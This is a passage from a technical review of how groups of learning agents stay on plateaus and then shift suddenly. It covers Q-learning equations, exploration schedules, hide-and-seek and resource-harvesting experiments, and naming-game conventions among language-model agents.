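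Both sets of equations have the same equilibrium, at 23% cooperation. It is always stable in the older equations, but in the new ones, at temperature 1, it is stable only up to a discount factor of about 0.75. At that value the equations go through a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, in which an equilibrium loses its stability and a steady cycle forms around it. The agents spiral in to the equilibrium at a discount factor of 0.7 and circle it forever at 0.8.

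The discount factor has this effect because it magnifies the estimates. When a partner changes from constant defection to constant cooperation, the value of always defecting rises from 1 to 5 if the agent ignores the future, but from 5 to 25 if the discount factor is 0.8. The estimate that the agent frequently updates follows this change, but the one it rarely updates does not, so the gap between them overshoots further.

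This is the strongest evidence so far that ordinary learning can produce the full pattern. The algorithm is standard, the plateau is thousands of times longer than the time an active estimate needs to adjust, and the equations explain both. Anyone logging the estimates would see the drift long before behaviour changed. But the group has only two agents, and both runs end in permanent oscillation, although the two-million-step run passes through a second plateau first.

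### Exploration that rises and falls

Developers often vary exploration during training, usually starting high and reducing it. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, treated the amount of exploration as a parameter that moves while the agents learn. One of their examples is a Stag Hunt, a coordination game in which the better outcome is also the riskier one:

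| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Hare | 2, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Stag is the better choice only if the partner picks it more than 60% of the time. If both agents use the softmax rule at temperature T and both choose stag with probability x, an equilibrium must satisfy

x = 1 / (1 + e^((1.5 − 2.5x)/T)).

At low temperatures there is one stable equilibrium near all stag and another near all hare. As T rises to about 0.363, the stag equilibrium slides down to 82%, merges with an unstable one and disappears. Solving the equation for agents that begin near all stag, with T rising slowly to 1 and then returning, gives:

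| Temperature | Share of stag as exploration rises | Share of stag as exploration falls back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 0.7% |
| 0.36 | 85% | 1.7% |
| 0.37 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 35% | 35% |

As exploration rises from 0.36 to 0.37, the agents switch from mostly choosing stag to almost never choosing it. Reducing exploration afterwards does not bring stag back (hysteresis). Leonardos and Piliouras proved that this kind of game has no equilibrium between 50% and 60% stag at any level of exploration, so no path of equilibria leads from hare back to stag. Sufficient exploration by just one of the two agents causes this shift, which reduces each agent's earnings from 3 to 1.5.

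The same procedure can help when the safer outcome is also the better one, because a burst of exploration then moves agents to it permanently. Depending on the game, exploring can raise or lower the agents' final payoffs by an arbitrarily large factor. When the two agents prefer different outcomes, the result depends on how strongly each one explores and when. In one such game, Leonardos and Piliouras kept the first agent's exploration schedule fixed and tried two schedules for the second. The agents returned to their original convention under only one of them.

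A shared exploration schedule can also make groups that never interact look connected, because it shifts them all at the same time. In a game with ten actions per player, Leonardos and Piliouras started separate pairs of agents from 100 different points, all with the same schedule. The pairs first settled on various outcomes, then played almost randomly when exploration peaked, and all finished at the same outcome when exploration fell.

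These equations are of the older type, which updates every action at every step. Both types have the same equilibria, so ordinary Q-learners also have these equilibria and lose the stag equilibrium at the same point. The timing may differ, though, because an ordinary Q-learner that has rarely chosen hare for a long time could keep choosing stag well past the bifurcation, until its estimate for hare caught up.

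### Several stable outcomes, chaos and two time scales

Many learning programs store a policy directly (the actor) and adjust it using a separate estimate of how well things are going (the critic). *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games* (Geng, Barfuss and colleagues, 2026) derives equations for two such agents in a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs depend on past behaviour. After mutual cooperation the game is in a prosperous state, where cooperating gives the partner a benefit b₁. After any defection it is in a degraded state, where cooperating gives the partner only b₂. The cost of cooperating, c, is the same in both states.

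Three outcomes can be stable. Constant defection is always stable, cooperating only in the prosperous state is stable if γ exceeds c/b₁, and cooperating in both states is stable if γ exceeds c/(b₁ − b₂). The threshold c/b₁ comes from comparing an agent that keeps cooperating in the prosperous state, which earns (b₁ − c)/(1 − γ) in total, with one that defects there, which earns b₁ once and nothing afterwards.

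Suppose b₁ = 5, b₂ = 2 and c = 1. Raising the discount factor past 0.2 creates one cooperative outcome, and raising it past one third creates the other, but agents that are already defecting keep defecting. A change in conditions can make a better outcome possible without causing any shift. The shift away from cooperation is abrupt. With a discount factor of 0.8, the equilibrium in which agents cooperate only in the prosperous state disappears once b₁ falls below 1.25.

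The same equations can also produce chaos in a game of pure conflict. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Geng and colleagues used a version with two states, with the winning rule reversed between them. With a discount factor of 0, the policies repeated exactly, and with 0.5 they followed a more complicated but still predictable path. With 0.95, a difference of a thousandth in the starting policies grew until the two paths were completely different. Agents that look far ahead were harder to predict in this game, and they were less stable in Goll and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma.

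Entropy regularisation, a common addition to such algorithms, rewards an agent for keeping its policy unpredictable. In the equations it pulls neighbouring paths together, and in the matching game it replaced the chaos with a steady state at equal probabilities. In the prisoner's dilemma, a moderate amount led to a mostly cooperative outcome even when agents began by defecting, while too much made them act at random. Exploration that destroys cooperation in a Stag Hunt can therefore promote it in another game, so adding more exploration is not a safe general remedy for a bad plateau.

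Geng, Barfuss and Chen, in *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*, extended this kind of analysis to 100 Q-learners on a lattice, each playing a two-state prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours. The shares of games in the prosperous and degraded states adjusted to the agents' current policies within about one time step, then followed the agents' estimates as these drifted slowly. This separation between fast and slow changes held when the learning rate was below about 0.001. With b₁ = 5, b₂ = 1.2, a cost of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.8, all the agents came to cooperate in both states, and ten simulated runs were nearly identical.

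Fast and slow phases of this kind differ from a plateau followed by a jump, because the slow drift can change behaviour smoothly throughout. They do make larger groups easier to analyse, since researchers can treat the game states as settled and study only the estimates, which determine where the group is heading.

### Learners that differ in speed

Most of these models give every agent the same learning rate. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) tests whether that matters, using 2,500 agents that all play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with one another. Each agent's reciprocity p is the chance that it cooperates after its partner cooperated, and its forgiveness q is the chance that it cooperates after its partner defected. At every step, each agent changes both traits in the direction that most improves its average payoff against the whole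 population, by an amount proportional to its learning rate. Both traits stay between 0.001 and 0.999.

One more act of cooperation lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's later cooperation by p − q, which is worth b(p − q) to the agent. Wolfe and Plotkin set c at half of b, so agents benefit from cooperating more only with partners whose reciprocity, p, exceeds their forgiveness, q, by more than 0.5. In a population of random strategies, p − q averages zero, so everyone starts by lowering both traits.

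Forgiveness soon reaches its minimum throughout the population, whatever the learning rates. Further change is then slow for most agents, because partners who never forgive seldom cooperate, and an agent's reply to cooperation hardly affects its payoff. What happens next depends on who is left with high reciprocity:

| | Equal learning rates (all 0.2) | Varied learning rates (0.01 to 0.39) |
|---|---|---|
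| After forgiveness collapses | Few highly reciprocal agents remain | Slow learners keep high reciprocity |
| Later course | Certain to reach constant defection by step 1,900 | All agents at maximum reciprocity by step 5,800 |
| Final behaviour | Constant defection, payoffs near zero | Generous tit-for-tat, payoffs close to full cooperation |

Generous tit-for-tat almost always returns cooperation and, with these payoffs, forgives about half of all defections. Slow learners make this strategy possible because they change later than fast learners. Early on, the most profitable change lowers reciprocity and forgiveness together, and fast learners lower both a lot. By the time slow learners have changed much, most of the population is defecting. Against constant defectors, the most profitable change lowers forgiveness 999 times as fast as reciprocity, so slow learners lose their forgiveness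 but keep their reciprocity. Their reciprocity then makes it worthwhile for others to reciprocate.

To find out when the populations' outcomes diverge, Wolfe and Plotkin swapped the learning rates once forgiveness had collapsed. The population that had begun with varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat when all its agents then learned at the same, sufficiently low rate. The population that had begun with equal rates still ended in defection when its rates varied from then on. The outcome depended largely on the distribution of reciprocity at the time of the swap, not on the later learning rates.

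An observer would struggle to tell from the moves how reciprocal the agents are. Two unforgiving agents with a reciprocity of 0.9 cooperate in only about 1% of rounds, and two with a reciprocity of 0.1 in about 0.1%. The trait that matters is hard to see because agents rarely use it, as with the neglected estimates of Q-learners. But this is better evidence that hidden differences can decide a group's future than that they produce a sudden shift, because the population with varied rates took thousands of steps to move from mutual distrust to generosity, and its agents did not all move at once.

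Varied learning rates also helped populations recover. Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed random fractions of populations that had reached generous tit-for-tat, in 500 simulations for each kind of learning. Every population with varied rates returned to full reciprocity, while no agent did in any population with equal rates. Small random disturbances to learning also led a population with equal rates to something like generous tit-for-tat, but they did not do this for an isolated pair.

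### What noise, memory and group size change

Equations for average behaviour leave out the randomness in which actions the agents try. Goll and colleagues' equations capture the rough length of a plateau but not the moment at which a particular run leaves it. They also preserve symmetry, so two agents with identical estimates stay identical forever, and even at a discount factor of 0.8 they converge to the equilibrium. Real learners try different actions within a few steps and then begin to diverge. The longest wait in the equations therefore occurs in a case that two independent learners could not reproduce.

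Luck can also move learners out of a state that the average equations call stable. For a Stag Hunt, Geng and colleagues calculated how often Q-learners leave mutual defection when they average B rounds before each update. If exploration is rare and B is large, the rate falls roughly as

exp[−B(P − S)² / (α(R − S)²)],

where R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection, and S what a lone cooperator gets. With their payoffs of R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, ten more rounds in each batch make the wait about 500 times as long. Batch size thus does what group size did when several agents had to err together.

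Experimenters can tell chance escape from a lagging estimate by halving the learning rate. If an estimate is catching up, the wait only doubles, because each try moves the estimate half as far. If the learners are waiting for a run of luck, the exponent in the waiting time doubles, which multiplies the wait by about 270,000 for batches of 20 rounds in this Stag Hunt.

It also explains two findings about networks that seem to conflict. In *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics*, agents with more neighbours learned faster, whereas in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, agents with fewer neighbours reached cooperation sooner. Agents with more neighbours play more rounds per update. This speeds up learning when the average drift already leads to cooperation, as it did in *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics*, but it slows the shift to cooperation when agents start in a stable state of defection and can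 leave it only by chance.

An older model shows that a correct theorem about the long run can be badly misleading about shorter runs when noise drives the change. In Pemantle and Skyrms, *Network formation by reinforcement learning*, six agents each choose two companions at every step and become more likely to choose them again. The weight of past meetings fades by a fraction x per step. The six always split into two closed groups of three eventually, but the time this takes grows exponentially in 1/x. When x was 0.4, 994 of 1,000 simulations split within a million steps. When it was 0.3, only 13 did, and when it was 0.2, none did. If the chance of splitting is constant over time, the average wait was about 200,000 steps at 0.4 and about 76 million at 0.3.

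Memory of a partner's moves changes which strategies are equilibria. Goll and colleagues' learners had no such memory and could not respond to a defection, so their cooperation was bound to be temporary at those settings. In Geng and colleagues' study, Q-learners that observed the previous round learned win-stay, lose-shift, the strategy of cooperating if both players made the same move last time and defecting otherwise. This strategy is stable when γ exceeds c/(b − c), which is 0.25 for their benefit of 5 and cost of 1. Long-lasting cooperation may therefore be an equilibrium when agents have memory, even though it would be a warning of a later breakdown in memoryless agents.

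When agents remember past moves, their strategies can also change while their behaviour stays almost the same. When Geng and colleagues let agents learn which of 100 strategies to use, the population ended up cycling permanently among generous tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and a strategy that does the opposite of tit-for-tat. Cooperation stayed close to 100% throughout the cycle, so a record of the moves would look like a plateau, as it does during neutral drift.

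In a pair, a change by one agent is already half of the collective shift, so pairs can't show whether a larger group would move together. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, populations of ten often reached different outcomes under the same conditions. Among populations of 1,000, a sharp boundary separated the conditions that led to defection from those that led to cooperation, because the share of highly reciprocal agents left after the collapse varied less from one population to the next. A large group can therefore be easier to predict than a small one if someone has measured the right trait, but near the boundary a slight difference in payoffs or learning rates determines whether the whole population defects or cooperates.

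## Training runs with neural-network agents

Larger simulations replace the Q-learner's short list of estimates with a neural network, which uses thousands or millions of adjustable weights to compute an agent's action from what the agent observes. Changing one weight alters the agent's choices in many situations, so researchers can seldom trace a plateau to one lagging estimate, as they could with two Q-learners. They mostly record behaviour and need further experiments to find out whether the agents' effects on one another caused a sudden change.

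### Hide-and-seek

The best-known sequence of plateaus and shifts in trained agents comes from a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. Hiders earned 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and seekers earned the opposite. Seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but they were not directly rewarded for doing so.

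| Games played | New behaviour | Effect on the other team |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Hiders run away, seekers chase | Hiders need cover |
| 25 million | Hiders lock boxes together as a shelter | Chasing no longer works |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelter | A shelter alone no longer protects |
| 110 million | Hiders first lock the ramps far away | Ramps no longer reach the shelter |
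| 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | Every loose box is a danger |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Riding no longer works |

Agents could ride a box because the simulator let them push themselves along while standing on it and holding it. The researchers had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage.

A ramp is little use to seekers until hiders build shelters, and hiders have no reason to lock ramps until seekers climb them. This dependence is strong evidence that the teams' effects on each other set the order of the stages, but it doesn't explain when the stages occurred. The 270 million games between ramp locking and box riding may just be how long seekers needed to find a rare sequence of moves by chance. If so, they might have found it just as soon against hiders that had stopped learning.

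All the agents also shared one policy network, so whatever one hider learned changed every hider at the next update. Agents with separate networks went through all six stages too, but they needed more games. Without a shared network, teammates may also switch strategies further apart in time.

Whether a plateau ended depended on the training set-up. The standard set-up took 34 hours to reach ramp locking. When Baker and colleagues cut the amount of play used for each update to a quarter, training never reached that stage. With one agent per team and no walls, only two stages appeared. A group can therefore seem to have settled when its training is too small or too uniform to produce the next discovery.

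### The shared-resource study

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a DeepMind experiment in which twelve agents with separate networks collected apples on a shared map. At each step, an empty spot had a 10% chance of regrowing an apple if it had at least five neighbouring apples, 1% if it had one or two, and no chance if it had none. Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps.

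The group went through three phases. In the naivety phase, which lasted until about episode 900, apples stayed plentiful while the agents learned to head for dense patches. In the tragedy phase, they picked so fast that the stock collapsed in every episode, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. Maturity began around episode 1,500. Agents learned to tag one another, first when apples were scarce and later when they were more plentiful, which left fewer agents picking at any moment. The harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. In an experiment where agents could not tag one another, they often still exhausted the apples even at the end of training.

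An agent training alone improved steadily and learned to pick sustainably. This supports a group-level cause, because a lone agent bears all the losses from its own overpicking. However, Perolat and colleagues ran this control on a smaller map.

Gradual learning could have caused the sudden collapse by carrying the group across a bifurcation in the apple stock. A patch thinned from five neighbouring apples to two regrows only a tenth as fast, so slightly quicker picking can be enough to make it die out. Sustainability had been falling steadily before episode 900, and the collapse itself took up to 600 episodes, not much less than the 900 before it.

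A shared schedule may have helped to synchronise the agents. Each agent's share of random moves fell steadily from 100% to 10% during training, which would have made them all more efficient pickers at about the same time. Giving the agents different schedules would show how much this mattered.

### Learned communication and cooperation

Agents that must invent a code have to learn signaling and listening together, since neither is useful without the other. In one two-agent task from *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026), an aerial observer could see which of four sectors held a goal, and a ground vehicle had to drive there. The observer could send one of four symbols at each step, but for roughly the first two million steps it used practically only one. The success rate later rose from 0.38, which looked like failure, to 0.98 by 13 million steps.

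The plateau was real, but a rise lasting up to 11 million steps is too slow to count as a sudden collective shift. Individual runs may still have jumped at different times, since averaging the runs would smooth out those jumps.

Whether learners cooperate can depend on what other opponents they face. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained networks that process the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against simple opponents with randomly chosen fixed rules, and had to work out from play which kind it faced. The learners came to cooperate across ten runs of each of two training methods. They ended in mutual defection when the researchers revealed the opponent's identity or removed the simple opponents.

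This is good evidence that the mix of partners decides the outcome, but weaker evidence of how sudden the shift is. One of the methods retrains each network from scratch in 30 phases and collects 20,000 games per phase. Its record therefore contains at most 30 different policies, and any change from one to the next looks sudden.

The other method, a standard actor-critic algorithm, produced something closer to a metastable state. In a follow-up with five random starts, pairs of learners moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back to mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute these reversals to unstable training. Restarting training many times from the cooperative stage would show how long cooperation usually lasts and whether it ends by chance.

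Two studies with many agents support sudden shifts less strongly than their terminology implies. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) trained groups to reach a common goal on a grid, with 50 runs for each of 19 combinations of grid size and crowding. Small, uncrowded groups coordinated reliably, large or crowded ones failed, and some groups in between alternated between success and collapse. These three "phases" are mostly differences between conditions rather than stages that one group passes through.

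Yamaguchi finds a double boundary between the phases by measuring how far each condition lies from a reference point in the middle range of success and stability. That distance would first shrink and then grow even along a smooth decline from success to failure, so a double boundary could appear without any abrupt change. The alternation within some runs is better evidence of instability. Although described as independent, the agents shared one network and differed only in an identity label. Without the label, the three phases disappeared, which suggests that they required small differences between agents.

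In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) had a single network control 900 agents on a lattice, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, and they switched learning off for the last 5,000 to measure cooperation. Cooperation collapsed in runs with more exploration during training, most severely when the payoffs strongly favoured defection. This result compares runs with different settings, so it doesn't show that any one group changed suddenly. Randomly dividing the agents among ten networks made the collapse less severe. Sharing a network makes agents change at the same time, but not necessarily abruptly.

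### A single network can also jump

A network learning alone can also plateau for a long time before its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, suddenly drops. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links such drops in language models to the moment when a network learns a particular attention pattern, a rule for which earlier words to draw on. The timing varies at random between training runs, so differences in timing are not evidence that other agents were involved.

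Saddle points are one cause of such plateaus. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v, and should return the input unchanged. It needs uv = 1, and its loss is (1 − uv)²/2. Training by gradient descent, which moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, gives

du/dt = v(1 − uv) and dv/dt = u(1 − uv).

At u = v = 0 neither weight moves. If both weights increase slightly the loss falls, and if one increases while the other decreases it rises, so the point is a saddle and not the bottom of a well. If both weights start at 0.001, their product P = uv follows

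dP/dt = 2P(1 − P).

This is the continuous form of steady growth from a tiny start. The product takes 5.8 time units to reach 10% of its target and only 2.2 more to reach 90%. If both weights start at a millionth, it takes 12.7 units to reach 10%, but the rise from 10% to 90% still takes 2.2.

The same equations describe two agents with a shared reward if u is how strongly a sender's signal depends on what it sees and v is how strongly a listener responds. A plateau of this kind can therefore occur inside one network or between two agents. Freezing the listener shows what its learning contributes:

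| Listener | Time to reach 10% of the target | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 0.001 and learns | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Frozen at 0.001 | 105,000 | 2.2 million |
| Frozen at 1 | 0.1 | 2.2 |

The sender makes almost no progress when the listener is unresponsive, and the plateau disappears when the listener is fully responsive. So finding a saddle point doesn't rule out a collective cause. The test is whether one agent would still have shifted suddenly if the others had stopped learning.

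In grokking, a different kind of late jump, a network first fits its training examples almost perfectly but does badly on new ones, then much later starts to do well on those too. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* distinguishes grokking from emergence because in grokking the training loss has already settled before the jump. Among learning agents, the nearest equivalent would be a long period of steady reward with familiar partners, followed by sudden success with unfamiliar ones. Training reward would not reveal this jump, so researchers would have to test agents regularly with partners they had never met.

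### Freezing, swapping and restarting

An experimenter can freeze an agent's partners partway through a plateau, so that only that agent keeps learning. If its behavior still shifts suddenly at about the usual time, its own learning is enough to explain the shift. In hide-and-seek, hiders should learn to lock ramps if the frozen seekers already climb them, but not if those seekers have never climbed one. The hide-and-seek study did not include this test.

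Weis and colleagues froze an agent that adapted to its opponent within each game, then trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, drawing it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two such extorters learned against each other, both became more cooperative. The experiment clearly separates the effect of mutual learning from that of one network's learning, but it compares only outcomes, not the timing of any sudden shift.

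Swapping partners between runs tests whether a skill belongs to an agent or to a particular group. Chauhan and Bera paired every sender from 25 runs of the observer-and-vehicle task with the listener from every other run, which made 600 pairs. Average success fell from 0.98 with the original partner to 0.14 with a stranger, so the agents' codes worked only with the partners they had trained with. A scripted driver without any messages scored 0.24. Translating one pair's symbols into another's recovered less than a quarter of the loss.

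That result shows that the two agents depend on each other, but not that they changed together. Pairing a sender and a listener saved at different times in the same run would be more informative. If a listener saved before the jump already succeeds with a sender saved after it, only the sender had to change.

Swapping agents can also have opposite effects depending on how their partners were trained. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, show this with simpler Q-learners that store their estimates in tables. On a ring of 64 patches, 448 cooperators produced a resource that they and 192 defectors consumed, and each agent learned only where to move. Zhang and Zhao then froze all the policies and recombined them. On a scale where random placement scores about 1, cooperators trained alongside defectors had a clustering score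 of 7.9 with those defectors and 11.0 with randomly moving ones, so the trained defectors had weakened the clusters. With cooperators from a different training history, the same defectors could strengthen them. Researchers therefore need to test swaps using partners with several training histories.

To find out why a plateau ends, an experimenter can save the whole state of training during it, including stored experience and the stage of any exploration schedule, and continue from that checkpoint many times with new random numbers. As with simpler learners, similar jump times suggest hidden progress, while widely scattered times suggest chance. Repeating this with all the partners frozen would show whether that progress depends on them.

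None of these multi-agent studies restarted a run from the middle of a plateau. The nearest experiment is a warm start by Chauhan and Bera, in a task where two robot arms move an object and only one can see the target. They first trained a listener with a scripted sender that used a fixed four-symbol code, then replaced the script with an untrained sender and let both agents learn. Average success was 0.86, compared with 0.56 for pairs that started from scratch. The ready-made listener probably helped, as in the frozen-listener calculation. But the warm-started agents also inherited trained movements and had twice as much training in total, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the listener alone.

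### What averages hide and single runs exaggerate

Suppose 25 runs each jump from failure to success within 100,000 steps, at moments spread evenly between 2 million and 13 million steps. Their average climbs in an almost straight line for 11 million steps, although no single run improves gradually. Averages of final results can also mislead. In the robot-arm task, pairs that started from nothing had a mean success rate of 0.56, but the runs fell into two clusters, so the mean was not a typical result.

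The opposite error is to publish one striking run. If a smooth but noisy learning process produces a convincing jump by luck in 5% of runs, a researcher who does 25 runs has a 72% chance of seeing at least one. Small samples also leave the frequency of a real pattern uncertain. Baker and colleagues plotted three main runs. Even if all three went through all six stages, a true success rate as low as 37% would be consistent with that result at the usual 95% confidence level.

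Estimates can change considerably as runs accumulate, so an early result can mislead. Chauhan and Bera reported that their warm start's advantage was 0.37 after 12 runs, 0.27 after 16 and 0.30 after 25.

Plotting every run separately avoids both errors. A researcher can also shift the runs in time so that their jumps line up, then average them. But lining up each run at its largest rise creates an apparent jump even in pure noise. The researcher can avoid this by using one set of test games to locate the jump and a separate set to measure its size.

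### Measuring stability agent by agent

Averaging over agents can hide changes too. If one agent's probability of cooperating rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while another's falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the group average stays at 0.5. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore follow each agent's parameters through training and apply four measures to their joint path:

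- The stationary distribution shows where the agents spend their time in the long run. A tight cluster suggests an equilibrium and a ring suggests a cycle.
- The Lyapunov exponent is the rate at which two nearly identical starts move apart. A negative value means that they converge, and a positive one suggests chaos.
- The correlation dimension describes the shape of the path. It is about 0 for a point and 1 for a loop, while a fractional value above 1 suggests chaos.
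- A recurrence plot has training time on both axes and a mark wherever the agents were in nearly the same state at both times.

The recurrence plot is the most useful of these for studying plateaus. A long stay in one state appears as a filled square block on the diagonal. A sudden shift starts a new block, and marks linking the two blocks appear only if the agents later return to the first state. A regular cycle appears as evenly spaced diagonal lines.

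Rudd-Jones and colleagues tested pairs of deep Q-learners in four small games, and three learners in a larger task, with eight runs each. In the prisoner's dilemma, the exponent was about 0 and the dimension was 0.44, which they interpret as settling. In matching pennies, the exponent was 0.039 and the dimension was 1.15, which they interpret as cycling. At that exponent, a small difference would double about every 18 updates, so mild chaos is also possible by their criteria.

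The learners were also sensitive to their settings. In matching pennies, raising the discount factor towards 1 suppressed the cycling, whereas a high discount factor had destabilised the simpler Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma. The deep learners settled when all exploration was removed at the end of training, but they kept cycling when a small amount remained. A setting that stabilises one algorithm or game therefore may not stabilise another.

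Most of these measures describe long-run behaviour, and Rudd-Jones and colleagues discard the early part of each run before estimating the stationary distribution. If a group's behaviour barely changes before it shifts, this could remove the plateau. Calculating the measures in a moving window would preserve it. Researchers should also record the agents' action probabilities, because a network's weights can keep changing while its behaviour stays the same.

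## Experiments on groups of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to decide what to do. In most experiments on groups of these agents, nobody trains the models during the run, so their weights stay fixed. The agents adapt because software writes their recent experience into the prompt, the text that the model receives before each choice. The same model can therefore answer differently after a different history. The agents learn only in the sense that past results change their later choices.

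Short memories rule out some explanations of a plateau. In the experiments where groups settle on a name, an agent's prompt lists only its last three or five meetings, so anything older soon stops affecting its choices. An outdated estimate lasted two million steps in the pair of Q-learners, but that can't happen here. Slow hidden change can build up only in a longer record, such as a long conversation or files that the agents keep. The experiments are also easier to repeat because the models' weights are fixed, so copying every agent's memory is enough to restart a group from the same state.

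### Settling on a name

In the naming game, agents meet in pairs and try to choose the same name without consulting each other. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with groups of 24 agents. Software picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt described a game between two players and did not mention a group. All the agents in a group used the same model, and the researchers tested four models.

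Several letters were about equally popular at first, and then one quickly took over. With three of the four models, groups had a shared convention by round 15, and groups of 200 took about as long. The collective shift was fast, but it came too early to follow a long plateau.

Some letters won much more often than others, although all of them carried the same reward. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues studied agents running on Llama 3.1 that could choose only Q or M. Their first choices split almost evenly. After a match they nearly always repeated the letter, and after a mismatch they nearly always switched to their partner's. The letters began to differ at the third choice, most of all after two mismatches, when agents that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while agents that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Matches on M therefore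 became more common, and each match made another more likely. M was the strong convention and Q the weak one, which tests of agents without any history would not have revealed.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models may just be reproducing research from their training data. When they described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a choice after a match, though fewer predicted that behaviour would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also argue that agreement is trivial if the game's rules make agents keep the last word that matched.

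Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models assumed the game had only two players. In a group, sticking to the first successful word would prevent agreement, because different pairs start with different words. They also cite experiments in which a few stubborn agents overturned a settled convention, even though the models' own advice was to keep repeating a successful choice. This is a good answer about collective shifts, because changing only whom the agents met changed what the group did. But prior knowledge may still influence how agents respond to one another, so the results may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

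### Larger groups

Calling a language model for every choice is too expensive for groups of thousands. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, avoided this by extracting each model's policy in advance. They gave the model every possible memory and recorded the probability it assigned to each of two words. With two words and five remembered meetings, there are

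1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365

possible memories, so a table of 1,365 probabilities can replace the model. In tests, simulations using the table closely matched groups that called the model directly. The method works only for narrow tasks, however. With ten words there would be about ten billion memories, and an agent that writes code or keeps notes has far too many possible histories to list.

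Larger groups were more predictable. For one pair of words, groups based on GPT-4o chose the strong word in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. Early chance matches can decide the outcome in a small group but average out in a large one. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

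Group size also affected the timing. Small groups agreed within a few rounds. Some medium-sized groups agreed quickly, while others stayed divided for a long time before settling on one word. These delays depended on chance and are the closest the group-size simulations came to a plateau followed by a shift. Very large groups took about the same time to agree in nearly every run.

### How large a minority must be

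Experiments with people provide a benchmark for the critical mass, the smallest committed minority that wins over the rest of the group. In 2018, Centola, Becker, Brackbill and Baronchelli estimated it at about 25% in laboratory groups playing a similar coordination game. Theoretical models give 10% to 40%, according to Flint Ashery and colleagues, and accounts of real social change range from 0.3% to 40%.

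Flint Ashery and colleagues measured the critical mass needed to overturn a convention among language-model agents. They filled every agent's memory with one convention and then added agents that always used another. The critical mass ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% (a majority), depending on the model and on which convention the group started with.

For most of the models, they counted a convention as overturned only if the group switched within 30 rounds. A time limit of this kind affects the result, because committed agents also shorten the wait for a chance shift. In the earlier example of ten agents that err 5% of the time, four agents must play A before the rest abandon B. Replacing some of the ten with agents that always play A gives:

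| Committed agents out of ten | Average wait at B (rounds) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 970 |
| 1 | 120 |
| 2 | 17 |
| 3 | 3 |

In small groups, a critical mass means little unless the observation time is also given. An experimenter who watched for 30 rounds would probably report a critical mass of two agents, and after 300 rounds would probably report a single agent. Over several thousand rounds, the experimenter would see the group shift without any critical mass.

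The critical mass also depends on which convention the minority promotes. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) calculated it in both directions for 28 pairs of words, using equations for very large groups based on four models' policies. In one pair, a minority of 3% was enough to move groups based on a DeepSeek model from the first word to the second, but the reverse change needed more than 63%. For another pair, the two figures were closer, at 21% and 29%. A reported critical mass of 25%, for example, is therefore incomplete without the old and new conventions.

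A group that resists a direct change from one convention to another may be easier to move by way of a third. Flint and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the possible routes through one intermediate convention needed less total commitment than the direct change. A group that took such a route would shift twice, with a plateau in between. This plateau resembles the intermediate steady states that speed up change in Ellison's models.

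A shift started by committed agents can often finish after they leave, because the agents they have already won over continue it. Removing a committed minority is therefore a good test of its influence only if the experimenter does it early enough. Someone who inspects a group after a shift may find no committed agents, even if such agents caused it.

### Well-connected positions

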